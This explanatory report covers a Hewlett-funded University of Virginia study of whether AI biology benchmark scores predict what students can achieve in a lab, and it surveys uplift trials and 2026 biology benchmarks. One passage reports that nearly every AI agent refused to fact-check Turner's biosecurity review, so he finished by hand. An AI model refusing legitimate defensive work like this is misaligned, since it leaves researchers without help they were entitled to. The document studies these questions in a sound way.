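# The Hewlett-funded University of Virginia study of AI biology benchmarks and laboratory ability

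## What did the Hewlett Foundation fund, and why does the question matter?

On 12 September 2026, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a private US charity, gave a team at the University of Virginia (UVA) $3.4 million to study AI models and laboratory biology. The team, led by geneticist and data scientist Stephen Turner, wants to know whether a model's scores on biology tests are a good guide to what people can do with its help. The university announced the grant on 8 October in the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026). The study has no results yet, but the team has promised practical guidance for AI developers and policymakers.

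Turner says that AI companies, governments and funders base decisions about biological risk largely on models' test scores. He asks how well such scores "predict what a person can actually do with a model", and notes that little research exists on this. The team plans to have roughly 150 biology students write or repair laboratory instructions, some with an AI model and some with only a web search. An outside company will then test the instructions on harmless organisms. Two computer scientists will also test whether they can remove risky knowledge from a model while keeping it useful.

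### Test scores and laboratory skill

Biosecurity is the protection of people, habitats and the food supply against diseases, pests, toxins and other biological threats. AI became a biosecurity concern once general-purpose models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, got good at answering specialist questions. A model that can help a student through a failed experiment might also help someone who wants to make a dangerous pathogen.

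Developers and outside groups judge a model's capabilities mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone can give the same benchmark to two models, or to a model and a human expert, and compare the results. LAB-Bench, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, has 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories, including reading scientific figures, searching databases and designing protocols (the written step-by-step instructions for an experiment). The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is smaller and closer to hands-on laboratory work. Its 322 questions are about troubleshooting in virus research and come with original photographs and microscope images, according to *Latest from the FMF*, a bulletin from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers.

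A model can take either test without anyone doing an experiment. In a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials, a correct answer is only part of the job. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, draw a comparison with cooking, where a good recipe book does not make its owner a great chef. Much of what an experienced biologist knows is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to convey in writing. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* pointed out in May 2026 that a textbook alone does not teach someone to work out why a delicate experiment failed and what to change the next time.

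The cooking comparison has a limit, because a model, unlike a recipe book, will answer follow-up questions for as long as the user asks them. This troubles Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, whose remarks to the *New York Times* appear in Turner's (2026) reading list, *September 2026 links*. But follow-up questions only help a user who notices that something is wrong, describes it well enough to get a relevant reply, and can tell a bad reply from a good one. Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed novices' conversations with AI models during a 2025 laboratory trial and found frequent incorrect advice. They concluded that missing hands-on skill was not the only obstacle.

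Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with a stated alternative, usually web search alone. A benchmark score doesn't measure uplift, because it describes the model's performance without a user. The choice of alternative matters because much of biology is already online, and people could have found some of the same information with a search engine. A paper led by the think tank RAND, whose abstract Signature Science (2026) reprinted, defines uplift studies as measuring AI's effect on human performance relative to a status quo. Most are randomised controlled trials, which assign people to groups by chance so that researchers can attribute later differences to what each group received.

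AI models can score well on biology benchmarks without measurably improving novices' laboratory work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. That summer the research group Active Site ran a wet-lab trial with 153 novices, and AI access had no significant effect on whether they completed its core tasks. The essay's author, who helped run the trial, reports that most of the specialists and forecasters who made predictions about it had expected AI to help more and were surprised by the result.

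### Why the scores have become harder to read

For some years, biology benchmarks were useful in one way even though nobody knew exactly how scores related to laboratory work. If a model scored well below experts, a company had a reason to think it would not turn a novice into one. METR argues in its essay that benchmarks have largely lost this use, because models now beat experts on most of them, and a high score does not establish danger in the way that a low score suggested safety. The research group Epoch AI came to a similar view after examining the biological risk tests of eight AI developers. It found that models quickly reached top marks on the published benchmarks, including those built to capture practical laboratory skill, and that the implications for actual risk remained uncertain. SecureBio, which has its own test, also calls the step from benchmark performance to real-world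 risk an open question.

Scores also become harder to interpret once models outperform the best humans. Shiv Muthupandiyan of SecureBio, in an essay that Turner excerpted in his September list, observes that an expert-level score has a fairly concrete meaning because people know what such experts can do in a laboratory. A higher score shows that the model has improved at biology, but not what the improvement means for risk. Researchers cannot test the dangerous skill directly, because they would have to build what they hope to prevent. Muthupandiyan expects them to rely on indirect evidence, including uplift in related, harmless tasks. The UVA study will provide evidence of this kind, because all its experiments will use non-pathogenic organisms and standard laboratory cell lines.

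If benchmark scores understate what a person can do with a model, a company may release it with weak safeguards. If they overstate it, the safeguards get in the way of legitimate biology for little gain in safety. Turner ran into the second problem with a long review of the field, which he posted shortly before the grant arrived. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) describes how he set a group of AI agents to check the review's facts. Nearly every model he tried ended up refusing because of the subject matter, and he finished the checking by hand. One researcher's experience proves little about safeguards in general, but it illustrates how over-cautious ones can hinder people who work on defence.

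People still rely on benchmarks because they are cheap and anyone can run them again on the next model. The June issue of Turner's newsletter, *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), summarises an essay by the biosecurity researcher Jasper Götting that defends them on these grounds. Götting sorts the evidence about AI and biological risk into four tiers. The lowest is argument from first principles, which started the field but doesn't convince sceptics. Next come benchmarks and similar tests, then uplift studies with real people, which are the gold standard but expensive, and finally an actual incident. Turner's question is whether benchmark scores track what people achieve, which concerns the gap between the second and third tiers that Götting calls rocky terrain. If they do, benchmarks can usually stand in for uplift studies; if they don't, many decisions rest on weaker evidence than the people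 making them suppose.

### The team

Turner holds a doctorate in human genetics from Vanderbilt University and was on the faculty of UVA's medical school from 2011 to 2019, where he founded and directed a bioinformatics centre, according to his profile at the UVA School of Data Science. He then left for industry and government consulting, and later for Colossal Biosciences, which works on bringing back extinct species. He is now back at UVA as an associate professor and the assistant dean for research, and he explains the move in *Stephen Turner on returning to academia*. By his own count, he has spent about 15 years in or near biodefence.

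Turner spent many of those years at Signature Science, the company that will do the laboratory work for the new study. He mentions the job in his newsletter and notes that the work was for the US government. Signature Science, a subsidiary of the Southwest Research Institute, is a consulting firm with its own laboratories. Its scientists will score the students' protocols and then try to carry them out.

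The company also has a commercial stake in the subject. Signature Science's *AI Safety & Performance Consultation Services* advertises uplift studies, benchmark questions with marking schemes, and a service in which its staff carry out protocols that a client's AI model has produced. In October 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation chose the company to develop benchmarks of chemical and biological capability, under an agreement that allows up to $3 million of orders (Signature Science, 2025). The company will therefore help to establish whether benchmarks predict laboratory ability while selling both benchmarks and the laboratory tests that would look more valuable if they don't. These interests would favor opposite results, which is somewhat reassuring. The scorers also won't know which group wrote which protocol, which protects the comparison between AI and web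 search. However, strict scoring could still lower the success rate of both groups.

Tom Hartvigsen and Chirag Agarwal, both at the School of Data Science, are the co-investigators responsible for the work inside the models. Hartvigsen specializes in model editing, which means changing what a trained model does without retraining it. In a 2023 interview from the UVA School of Data Science, *Tom Hartvigsen on Making Large Language Models More Reliable*, he describes GRACE, a method that adds a small module to a large model to store known mistakes and their corrections. When a new input resembles an old mistake, the module applies the correction. That research aimed to keep models accurate and up to date, so removing hazardous biological knowledge is a new use for a related skill.

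Agarwal runs the Aikyam Lab, a UVA research group that works to explain how AI models arrive at their outputs and to make the models safe. Its work in 2026 includes a paper on why some knowledge is harder to remove from a language model than other knowledge. This removal, called unlearning, changes a trained model so that it no longer holds or uses the chosen knowledge.

The last partner is UVA's National Security Data and Policy Institute, which dates from 2024 and will connect the results to policy decisions. It has done similar work before, such as briefing the US Senate's intelligence committee on international competition in AI research. According to UVA Batten's *Potter to Lead New National Security Data and Policy Institute*, the institute began as a partnership with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, and has the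 support of a $20 million contract.

### The funder and the size of the grant

Hewlett began funding work on AI and biology fairly recently, though it has funded work on nuclear security and, for a decade, on cyber policy. On 16 July 2026, at the Aspen Security Forum, the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced an Emerging Technology and Security Initiative, under which it aims to give $100 million through 2031 for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. The initiative's three priorities are reducing the security risks of fast-moving technologies, "beginning with biotechnology and quantum computing", protecting critical infrastructure, and supporting global governance.

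The foundation announced $10 million of exploratory grants in February, and in July it planned another $10 million for the rest of 2026. The UVA award fits the second batch in date and subject, but linking them is a guess because it is not public which Hewlett programme paid for the study. If the award did come from that batch, it would take up about a third of the money. It is large by the standard of the February round, in which Vanderbilt University, one of the two main recipients, got $2.5 million over two years for research on AI-driven information warfare (*Project Sift*, Vanderbilt University, 2026).

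METR's essay allows a better comparison because it lists the costs of earlier work on the same problem: $1.9 million for the Active Site trial, $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT. Hewlett's grant is nearly 1.8 times the cost of the Active Site trial, the largest comparable trial listed, and more than eight times that of the VCT, the best-known virology benchmark. The comparison is rough because the UVA money has to cover a trial, the laboratory work that follows it, the research on editing models and the policy work. The LAB-Bench figure may also be too high for a single benchmark, since it matches a $2,946,250 grant that the funder Open Philanthropy recommended for FutureHouse to create biology benchmarks over two years.

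Developers can also rerun a benchmark on every new model, while a trial covers only the models its participants used. Four new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) came out while Active Site's trial was under way. METR's author replies that models outgrow most benchmarks within months, so benchmarks and trials differ less in cost per useful year than they seem to. The same author does not think money is the main obstacle to running more trials, because Active Site's needed four people's full attention for over a year and people who can organise such a trial are scarce.

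Other funders have supported this kind of work for longer. The Frontier Model Forum supported the VCT through its AI Safety Fund and, together with the pandemic-prevention nonprofit Sentinel Bio, paid for a large wet-lab trial with novices. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, the name used in its *Request for Proposals*. Its biosecurity team expects to direct more than $100 million in a single year, across a field much wider than AI. The circle of funders and grantees is small. When the Hewlett Foundation (2026) listed the recipients of its first exploratory grants in April, Sentinel Bio was among them.

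## How will the study be run, and what can such a design show?

In the Active Site trial, the same novices consulted the AI models and did the laboratory work. In the UVA study, students will write the instructions for an experiment and professional scientists will carry them out, so a student's lack of laboratory skill cannot spoil the result. The study tests the instructions that a student can produce with a model or a search engine.

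### From the student's screen to the laboratory

The roughly 150 participants will be later-year undergraduates and first-year graduate students, all in biology, biomedical research or similar subjects, according to the UVA School of Data Science. Active Site's participants had minimal laboratory experience, whereas many of these students will probably have taken laboratory courses. That training could push the result either way, because trained students can ask a model better questions and are more likely to spot a bad answer, but they also need less help.

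The team will then randomly assign the students to use a frontier model or web search alone. The students will write protocols or troubleshoot them, which means finding out why a protocol fails and correcting it. It is not clear from the announcement whether each student will do both.

Random assignment guards against self-selection. If the students chose their own tool, the abler or more enthusiastic ones might favour the AI model, and nobody could tell whether better results came from the model or from the students themselves. Random assignment tends to spread such differences evenly between the groups, including differences that nobody measured. One group can still be stronger by chance, especially if the groups are small.

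The students with only web search form the control group, and their results give an estimate of how many protocols would have worked without AI. If there were no control group, successes that would have happened anyway would count in the model's favour.

Signature Science will score each protocol and then try to carry it out, without knowing which group wrote it. This blinding guards both steps against bias. A scientist who expects AI models to make confident mistakes might mark their protocols harshly, and an enthusiast might be lenient. In the laboratory, written instructions always leave some small decisions open, and a scientist who wants a protocol to work can unknowingly make choices that rescue it. Blinding makes such rescues about equally likely for both groups, though it does not prevent them. It may be imperfect, since chatbot text often has a recognisable style, and someone who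 reads dozens of protocols could start to guess which group wrote each one.

Turner's reason for carrying out the protocols, rather than only having experts mark them, is that text-only evaluations "tend to reward plausible narration" (*Press the Red Button, Dave*, February 2026). Mistakes that look plausible on paper are more likely to show up in the laboratory. The paper's title refers to a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which an early version of the AI assistant kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. An expert marking those instructions at a desk might well have missed the mistake.

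The team will therefore have two results for each protocol, a score from an expert reader and an outcome in the laboratory. If the scores often don't match the outcomes, evaluations that rely on expert marking alone may be unreliable.

A physical outcome has its own weaknesses, since experiments sometimes fail because of cells in poor condition or someone's mistake rather than faulty instructions. The announcement does not specify how often Signature Science will repeat an attempt, or how far its scientists may depart from the text. If they follow every protocol to the letter, some will fail over trivial omissions, but if they use their own judgment freely, they will mask real faults. Neither policy should favour one group as long as the blinding holds, but either could make a true difference between the groups harder to detect.

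### The case that Turner wanted someone to test

Turner had argued for an experiment of this kind six months before the grant. In March, *From Protocol to Pipette* (Turner, 2026) compared two trials that had appeared the month before. In the Active Site trial, by Hong and colleagues, AI made no significant difference to whether novices completed the laboratory work. In the other, by Zhang and colleagues, novices answered biology questions at a computer, and those with AI did far better than those without.

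Turner thought the results were compatible. The first trial tested physical execution, where dexterity and familiarity with equipment matter a lot, and the second tested knowledge and reasoning. He concluded that the mental obstacles to dangerous biology were breaking down faster than the physical ones.

Neither trial covered a person who designs an experiment with AI and leaves the laboratory work to trained staff or a cloud laboratory, which uses automated equipment to run experiments for remote customers. Turner gave the biotechnology company Ginkgo's recently launched service as an example. He argued that this arrangement would remove most of the barriers Hong and colleagues found and make the abilities Zhang and colleagues measured directly usable. He called a controlled test of this route, with physical outcomes, "the next important experiment".

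The UVA study comes close to this, with two differences. Turner's essay was about novices, but the study will recruit students who already know some biology. He also had both people and machines in mind, but the announcement mentions only Signature Science's attempts in a real laboratory. Unlike a machine, which performs only the specified steps, a scientist fills gaps from experience. If the scientists have much freedom to do so, the study could make AI-written instructions look more dependable than they would be in an automated laboratory.

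The division of labour also limits what the study can show about the students. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos pilot paper by Romero-Severson, Harvey, Generous and colleagues (2025), distinguishes between helping someone plan a protocol and helping them carry it out, and calls only the latter "real uplift". By that definition, the UVA study measures help with planning, although it checks the plans in a laboratory. Even a very strong result would not show that AI can turn a student into a competent experimenter.

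One can also doubt how much Turner's scenario adds to the danger. It assumes that someone with harmful aims can get skilled people to do the work, or place an order with a laboratory that doesn't notice its purpose. Skilled people might not need a novice's protocol anyway. The experiment cannot show how often a person would have such access, because Signature Science's cooperation is part of the design. But in legitimate research, one person often plans an experiment and another performs it, so the result will interest even readers who find the threat far-fetched.

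### Uplift from one model and prediction across models

Turner's stated question is about predictive validity, or how well a test score predicts performance on the real task the test stands for. The comparison in the announcement measures uplift instead.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of the AI group's protocols work, compared with 40% of the control group's. The uplift is 20 percentage points. Suppose also that the model scored 70% on a biology benchmark. One score and one uplift figure are compatible with almost any relationship between the two. Uplift might rise steadily with the score, jump once models pass a certain level, or be unrelated to the score. The team therefore couldn't use these two numbers to predict the uplift from a model that scores 80%.

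A trial of a single model would still be useful. If a model with a very high benchmark score gave the students no measurable advantage, that would be a second such case, after Active Site's. A large advantage would be harder to interpret, because it might have little to do with what the benchmark measures. The announcement refers to "a frontier AI model" and does not explain how the team will relate scores to laboratory outcomes, though the team may well have a plan that it has not published.

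The number of students limits the study's precision. If the team splits 150 students evenly, each student contributes one protocol and about half the protocols work, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is about plus or minus 16 percentage points. METR's essay on the Active Site trial gives 15 points as an example of the larger uplift that a future trial might find. An effect of that size could easily go undetected. If half the students in each group wrote protocols and half repaired them, the margin for each task alone would grow to about 23 points. Collecting more protocols from each student would narrow the margin, but less than collecting the same number from new students, because one person's attempts tend to be similar.

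Researchers disagree about how much this sort of precision matters. After trying their procedure on volunteers, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies. They want researchers to describe how AI changes what people do rather than seek a single verdict on whether uplift occurred. Their ten participants were too few for a firm verdict, but they meant the argument to apply generally. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) take a more conventional view in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. They want reports to state clearly what an experiment has enough statistical power to show. Power is the chance that an experiment will detect a real effect of a given size.

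The conventional view seems to fit the UVA study better, because whether scores predict outcomes is a quantitative question. Description could still help explain the results. Turner was impressed by the Los Alamos approach. In February he wrote that he was assembling a small team for larger uplift studies and promised to emphasize "high-resolution observational data". The announcement, however, does not mention any plan to record how the students use the models.

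### What the team has not made public

The fullest public description of the study is a short university news article. It does not specify which AI model or models the students will use, which versions, or whether they will use an ordinary commercial product with its usual safeguards. Those safeguards could matter even with harmless organisms, since models refused to help Turner fact-check his own review.

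The announcement also doesn't name the benchmarks or give the number of students for each task or a timetable. A model's ranking can depend on which benchmark the team picks. A finding that scores do or don't predict laboratory results will apply most directly to the benchmarks in the study.

There is no mention either of preregistration, the practice of publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Preregistration stops researchers from trying many analyses and reporting the one with the most striking result. The temptation to do so could be considerable here, because several benchmarks, two kinds of task and two measures of success would give the team many pairs of numbers to compare, and some would match by chance. Active Site preregistered its trial, and the UVA team may still preregister this study before it begins.

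The team has not announced who will decide what it may publish. The Frontier Model Forum set such rules in advance for the large novice trial it helped fund. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review all the results before publication, and its review would determine whether and when they were released. The UVA experiments are harmless in themselves, but a finding about which models help most, or with which tasks, could be more sensitive. The work on removing risky knowledge from models might raise similar concerns.

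### Difficulties that other uplift trials have met

People who run uplift trials have described many of the problems the UVA team will face. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025 for the RAND-led study *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The interviewees had worked on 16 studies, six of them about biology, with a median of 110 participants. The UVA study would be somewhat larger. One interviewee was Danielle LeSassier, who leads AI biosafety at Signature Science, so someone at the company that will judge the protocols already knows these difficulties.

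The interviews are a good source on what goes wrong in practice, because much of it is never published. Three of the 16 studies were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons. But the researchers approached 53 people to get 16 interviewees, and only one of those worked at an AI company. The interviews also can't show how much any of the problems distorts a trial's results.

Paskov and colleagues list nine difficulties and consider only one truly specific to language models: the model can change during the experiment. A developer may update it or adjust its safety filters without telling anyone. One interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity study, saw a model refuse more requests after an update. If some participants use the old version and others the new one, they have not all received the same treatment. If everyone gets the update at the same time, the comparison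 between groups can still be valid, but the result no longer describes any single model.

Model updates during the study are less of a problem for the UVA design than they were for Active Site's eight-week trial, because an update cannot change a protocol that a student has already handed in, however long the laboratory work takes. The students may finish their part quickly, although without a timetable this is a guess. The design does not stop the results from going out of date. Developers may have replaced the model the students used by the time Signature Science has tested every protocol. When Rodriguez and colleagues compared models from mid-2025 and 2026, the newer ones gave more accurate advice.

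McCaslin and colleagues warn that the AI features now in search engines can expose a control group to AI when it is supposed to work without it. The UVA control group will have "just a web search", and it is unclear from the announcement whether that includes AI-generated answers. If it does, the measured uplift will probably be smaller than it would be against a control group using an older search engine. Including these answers may be reasonable, because people who search the web today do see them, but it would make the result hard to compare with earlier trials. One of the interviewees worried about a "boiling frog" effect, in which each new study gives its control group slightly better tools and nobody notices how far AI's total contribution has grown.

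Participants can also break the rules. In a drug trial, as one interviewee pointed out, the control group usually cannot get the drug, but anyone can open a chatbot at home. Students on the same course may also share what they have learned from a model. The UVA students could well know one another if they come from a single university, but the announcement does not specify where they are recruited. Home use and sharing both tend to make the groups more alike and so hide some of the uplift. Blinded execution does not solve this, because Signature Science could judge a protocol perfectly and the result would still be counted under the control group, even if a model had helped to write it. Rewards for good work may make the problem worse by giving the control group a reason to cheat, but without rewards participants may not try as hard as people with a real goal would.

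Blinding can reduce the effect of expectations but not remove it. Students will know whether they are using an AI model. Those who have one may work with more confidence, and those who don't may feel disadvantaged and give up sooner. Paskov and colleagues describe blinding the people who assess the results as a partial solution. In the UVA study, this should keep the scientists' opinions of AI from affecting the scores and the laboratory work, but the students' opinions can still affect what they write.

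The interviewees also worried about how representative a trial can be. Researchers cannot recruit the people they are most worried about, so they study substitutes, whose motives and circumstances differ. They can also test only a few of the many possible tasks. One interviewee said that a trial that finds no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on others. Both concerns apply to a study of students who work with harmless organisms. Blinded execution makes the results on the chosen tasks more trustworthy, but does not solve the problem of representativeness.

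People's skill with AI also varies and changes over time. One interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Random assignment should keep the comparison fair by spreading experienced users across both groups. But it doesn't show what a highly practised user could do, which may be what a policymaker most wants to know. Another interviewee complained that people don't distinguish how well users do with a model now from how well they might do after a few years of learning.

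METR's essay similarly argues, in discussing the Active Site trial, that a trial measures a model's capability combined with the participants' ability to use it, so it may understate what the model can do for more skilled users. For instance, forty percent of the participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. Outside developers may also need months to build tools that get more out of a new model. The author presents this as a hypothesis and says that nobody yet knows whether trials understate or overstate AI's real-world effect.

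In the UVA study, professionals carry out the students' protocols, so poor bench technique will not lead it to understate the AI's effect. The study may even overstate that effect, since few people who write a protocol have professionals to carry it out. The students' skill with the model will still affect the result. If the AI group does no better than the control group, a sceptic could argue that more practised users would have got better protocols from the same model.

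## What do biology benchmarks measure, and how well do models score?

Some biology benchmarks are multiple-choice quizzes, while others give a model two hours to plan a laboratory project with software tools. The best models of 2026 beat experts on most of the older question-and-answer tests but fail most of the tasks on several newer ones, so the UVA team's findings will partly depend on which benchmark it chooses.

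The tests cover factual recall, experiment troubleshooting, data analysis, and long tasks that a model carries out as an agent, using tools and working through many steps by itself.

### How researchers build a benchmark

Paid specialists write most of the tasks. A group of 173 scientists wrote LifeSciBench, a set of 750 research tasks that OpenAI released in June 2026. Liu, Ho and colleagues required each writer to have a doctorate and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. For LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) hired people who had a PhD in biology or a related subject or were working towards one. For some tasks, a biologist wrote 20 question templates about DNA and protein sequences, and the team expanded each into 20 questions.

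Problems that specialists invent may be tidier than real work. Benchling, whose software biologists use to keep laboratory records, took its tasks from those records instead. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compares published protocols with the versions scientists later adapted for their own experiments. It turns the differences into 149 questions, each reviewed by at least two scientists with PhDs.

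Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to grade, but the model can see the right answer among the options and may guess it. Open answers need a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. LifeSciBench has 19,020 such points, about 25 per task. Grading thousands of long answers by hand for every new model would be slow and expensive, so another AI model usually does it. In Benchling's test, the grader, GPT-5.6 Terra, was also one of the nine models being tested. Sivakumar and colleagues tried a second grader and saw no significant difference in the scores, though they accept that AI grading of open answers is imperfect. Some tasks can be checked more strictly because software can calculate the right answer or simulate the experiment.

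A score of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same test, so researchers usually have experts take it too. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* compares the model's scores with those of PhD-level experts, and on *ABC-Bench*, a set of biology tasks for agents, every agent tested beat the median expert. Such baselines depend on who the experts were and how hard they tried. Laurent and colleagues report that models have overtaken people on LAB-Bench's questions about cloning (here, assembling pieces of DNA), but they repeat the original paper's caveats about the human scores.

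Several newer benchmarks have no human baseline. Benchling's reviewers checked that its questions could be answered, and Sivakumar and colleagues treat this as a substitute for having experts answer them. Liu and colleagues had 453 independent experts judge whether LifeSciBench's tasks were realistic, rather than do them. Nobody can tell from these two benchmarks alone whether a model is better or worse than a working scientist.

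### Recall and troubleshooting

The first benchmarks tested factual recall. Laurent and colleagues argue that several well-known science tests, including GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), measure rote knowledge more than the way researchers work.

LAB-Bench was an early attempt to test more than recall. In *LAB-Bench*, the July 2024 announcement of the benchmark, Rodriques (2024) wrote that most scientific evaluations measured knowledge, whereas FutureHouse wanted to know whether models could do the tasks that research requires. The questions were still multiple-choice, and they left out some of the work. For example, a model asked about a figure received the figure and did not have to find it in a paper.

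SecureBio's virology test, the VCT, is harder to pass by guessing. Each question comes with several statements, and test-takers get credit only if they identify all the true ones. Götting and colleagues, who introduced the test in a 2025 paper, gave virologists questions matched to their specialities and let them use the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The experts' low average shows how difficult the questions are. It also makes "better than an expert" less impressive than it sounds, since o3 still got more than half the questions wrong.

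LABBench2 has more than 1,900 tasks, most of which need an open-ended answer. Some require the model to find the right paper and then the right figure or table in it. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench for the types of task that both versions cover. They could read a figure well when it was given to them, but did much worse when they had to find it. They had particular trouble with specialised scientific databases, even with web search.

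The part of LABBench2 closest to the UVA students' work is a set of 125 troubleshooting questions. An expert takes a real protocol and introduces a mistake that would clearly ruin the result. The model is told what went wrong in the experiment and must identify the mistake. This gives the grader a definite answer to check against, but it simplifies the problem. A biologist with a failed experiment doesn't know that the protocol contains exactly one serious error, or that the fault is in the protocol at all.

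Benchling's questions are more open-ended. The model receives a published protocol and a request in a scientist's own words, and may have to check a plan, interpret a measurement, find a fault or adapt a procedure. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 59.2% of the available points, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Models were relatively good at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, but weaker when the answer depended on tacit knowledge, such as knowing which of several workable approaches an expert would choose.

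In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Benchling president Singhal says the models' typical mistakes were answers that sounded sensible on paper but treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't, or missed small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment.

### Data analysis and work by agents

Data analysis is hard to test because two competent scientists can analyse the same messy data differently and both have good reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes 129 problems that avoid this by using simulated datasets, so the designers know the true answer and can check that plausible but wrong analyses fail. Reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems, or 31.5% in a mode that uses more computing power. One reviewer thought that most of the agents failed because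 they weren't cautious enough about faults in the data.

Simulated data makes grading cleaner but tasks somewhat less realistic. *BixBench3* (2026) instead uses data from published studies. Each of its 20 tasks requires an agent to redo a study's analysis from the raw data, which averages 67 gigabytes per task, and graders compare the agent's files with the published results.

BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI released on 6 November 2026, is a set of 100 routine tasks that test how well agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that the company built it because charts and images selected for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of daily laboratory work. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports that the tasks come from real experiments at Ligo, an enzyme-design company, and include photographs of gels and bacterial colonies,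 microscope images and instrument readings. Interpreting unclear results is a skill that a person troubleshooting with a model would often need.

Benchling has also tested whether agents can plan a whole project. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) sets 65 tasks in which an agent must plan how to build pieces of DNA or decide which ones an experiment needs. In 50 of them, a simulator runs the agent's plan and accepts any route that ends in exactly the right product. There is no partial credit. GPT-6 Astra's plans worked in 27.0% of attempts. Many plans were mostly correct but failed because of a few bad decisions.

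In one design task, the agents almost always edited the DNA correctly but did not work out what the experiment had to show. Of the 39 sets of DNA constructs they submitted, 38 had all four of the obvious constructs built correctly. None included a fifth, a control that the experiment needed to rule out another explanation, although several agents had mentioned that explanation in their written answers.

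Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) found something similar with *LabBench*, a 20-task benchmark from the company Gamow Labs that is unrelated to LAB-Bench. They gave agents the records a real laboratory had at a decision point and asked what to do next. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. This suggests that a person who knows what to point out could get much more from a model than its score indicates, and a person who doesn't might get less.

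### How scores have changed since 2025

In 2025 the biosecurity researcher Lennart Justen compared 27 models on eight biology benchmarks and found that the best models outscored experts on several, including the text-only questions of the VCT. Scores on some older tests had levelled off well below 100%. Justen took this as a sign that those tests could no longer measure improvement and that some of their answer keys were wrong. At that point, a small difference between two scores may reflect mistakes in the test.

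Developers have since replaced many of these tests with harder ones, but some of the replacements are also becoming too easy. Liu and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that current models had mostly mastered the original BixBench, a data-analysis test from 2025. OpenAI's best model scored below 5% when the company began work on the first version of GeneBench. By the time GPT-5.6 Sol reached 28.7% on the harder GeneBench-Pro, the company thought models might master that test too by the end of the year. SecureBio found that, on three of its four knowledge benchmarks, the same model outscored every model it had tested before.

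The newest results come from a neighbouring field, medicinal chemistry. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces MedChemBench, which has 99 problems on interpreting molecular structures and choosing which compounds to test. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2% of the credit, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, earned 84.5%.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best published result | Model | Published in 2026 | Source |
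|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench | 750 | 36.1% of tasks passed | GPT-Rosalind | June | Liu and colleagues |
| GeneBench-Pro | 129 | 31.5% of problems solved | GPT-5.6 Sol (Pro mode) | June | OpenAI |
| BenchBench-Protocol | 149 | 59.2% of points | Claude Opus 5 | August | Sivakumar and colleagues |
| LabBench (Gamow Labs) | 20 | 40.8% of criteria met | GPT-6 Astra | September | Reilly and colleagues |
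| BenchBench-Cloning | 65 | 30.6% of attempts passed | GPT-6 Astra | October | Sivakumar and colleagues |
| MedChemBench | 99 | 84.5% of credit | GPT-6.2 Astra | Late in the year | OpenAI |

These percentages are not comparable, because some count points and others count only complete successes. On LifeSciBench, for example, GPT-Rosalind earned 57.6% of the points on average but passed only 36.1% of the tasks.

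The low scores also partly reflect how the designers picked their tasks. Benchling selected difficult questions, and Sivakumar and colleagues warn that the scores may not show how well models handle the routine adjustments that make up most laboratory work. Gamow Labs reworked any task that an AI model passed easily, and OpenAI used its own models to make GeneBench-Pro harder. A benchmark has to be hard enough to distinguish the best models, but a score of 30% does not mean that a model would fail 70% of a biologist's ordinary requests.

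### What one LifeSciBench score leaves out

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, passed 36.1% of the tasks in LifeSciBench, or about 271 of 750 in an average run. An answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the points in the task's rubric. The model had internet access and one attempt at each answer, with no follow-up questions. GPT-5.5 passed 25.7% of the tasks in the same setting, so GPT-Rosalind is clearly better at this kind of work. OpenAI built both the models and the test, as Liu and colleagues disclose.

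The overall score combines very different kinds of work. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that the model passed 57.7% of tasks that connect laboratory findings to medical treatment, but only 30.7% of tasks in design, optimisation and prediction, which include designing protocols. It passed 45.1% of text-only tasks and 28.1% of those with attached files or web links. The design score is probably a better guide than the overall score for the UVA study, because students will write and repair protocols.

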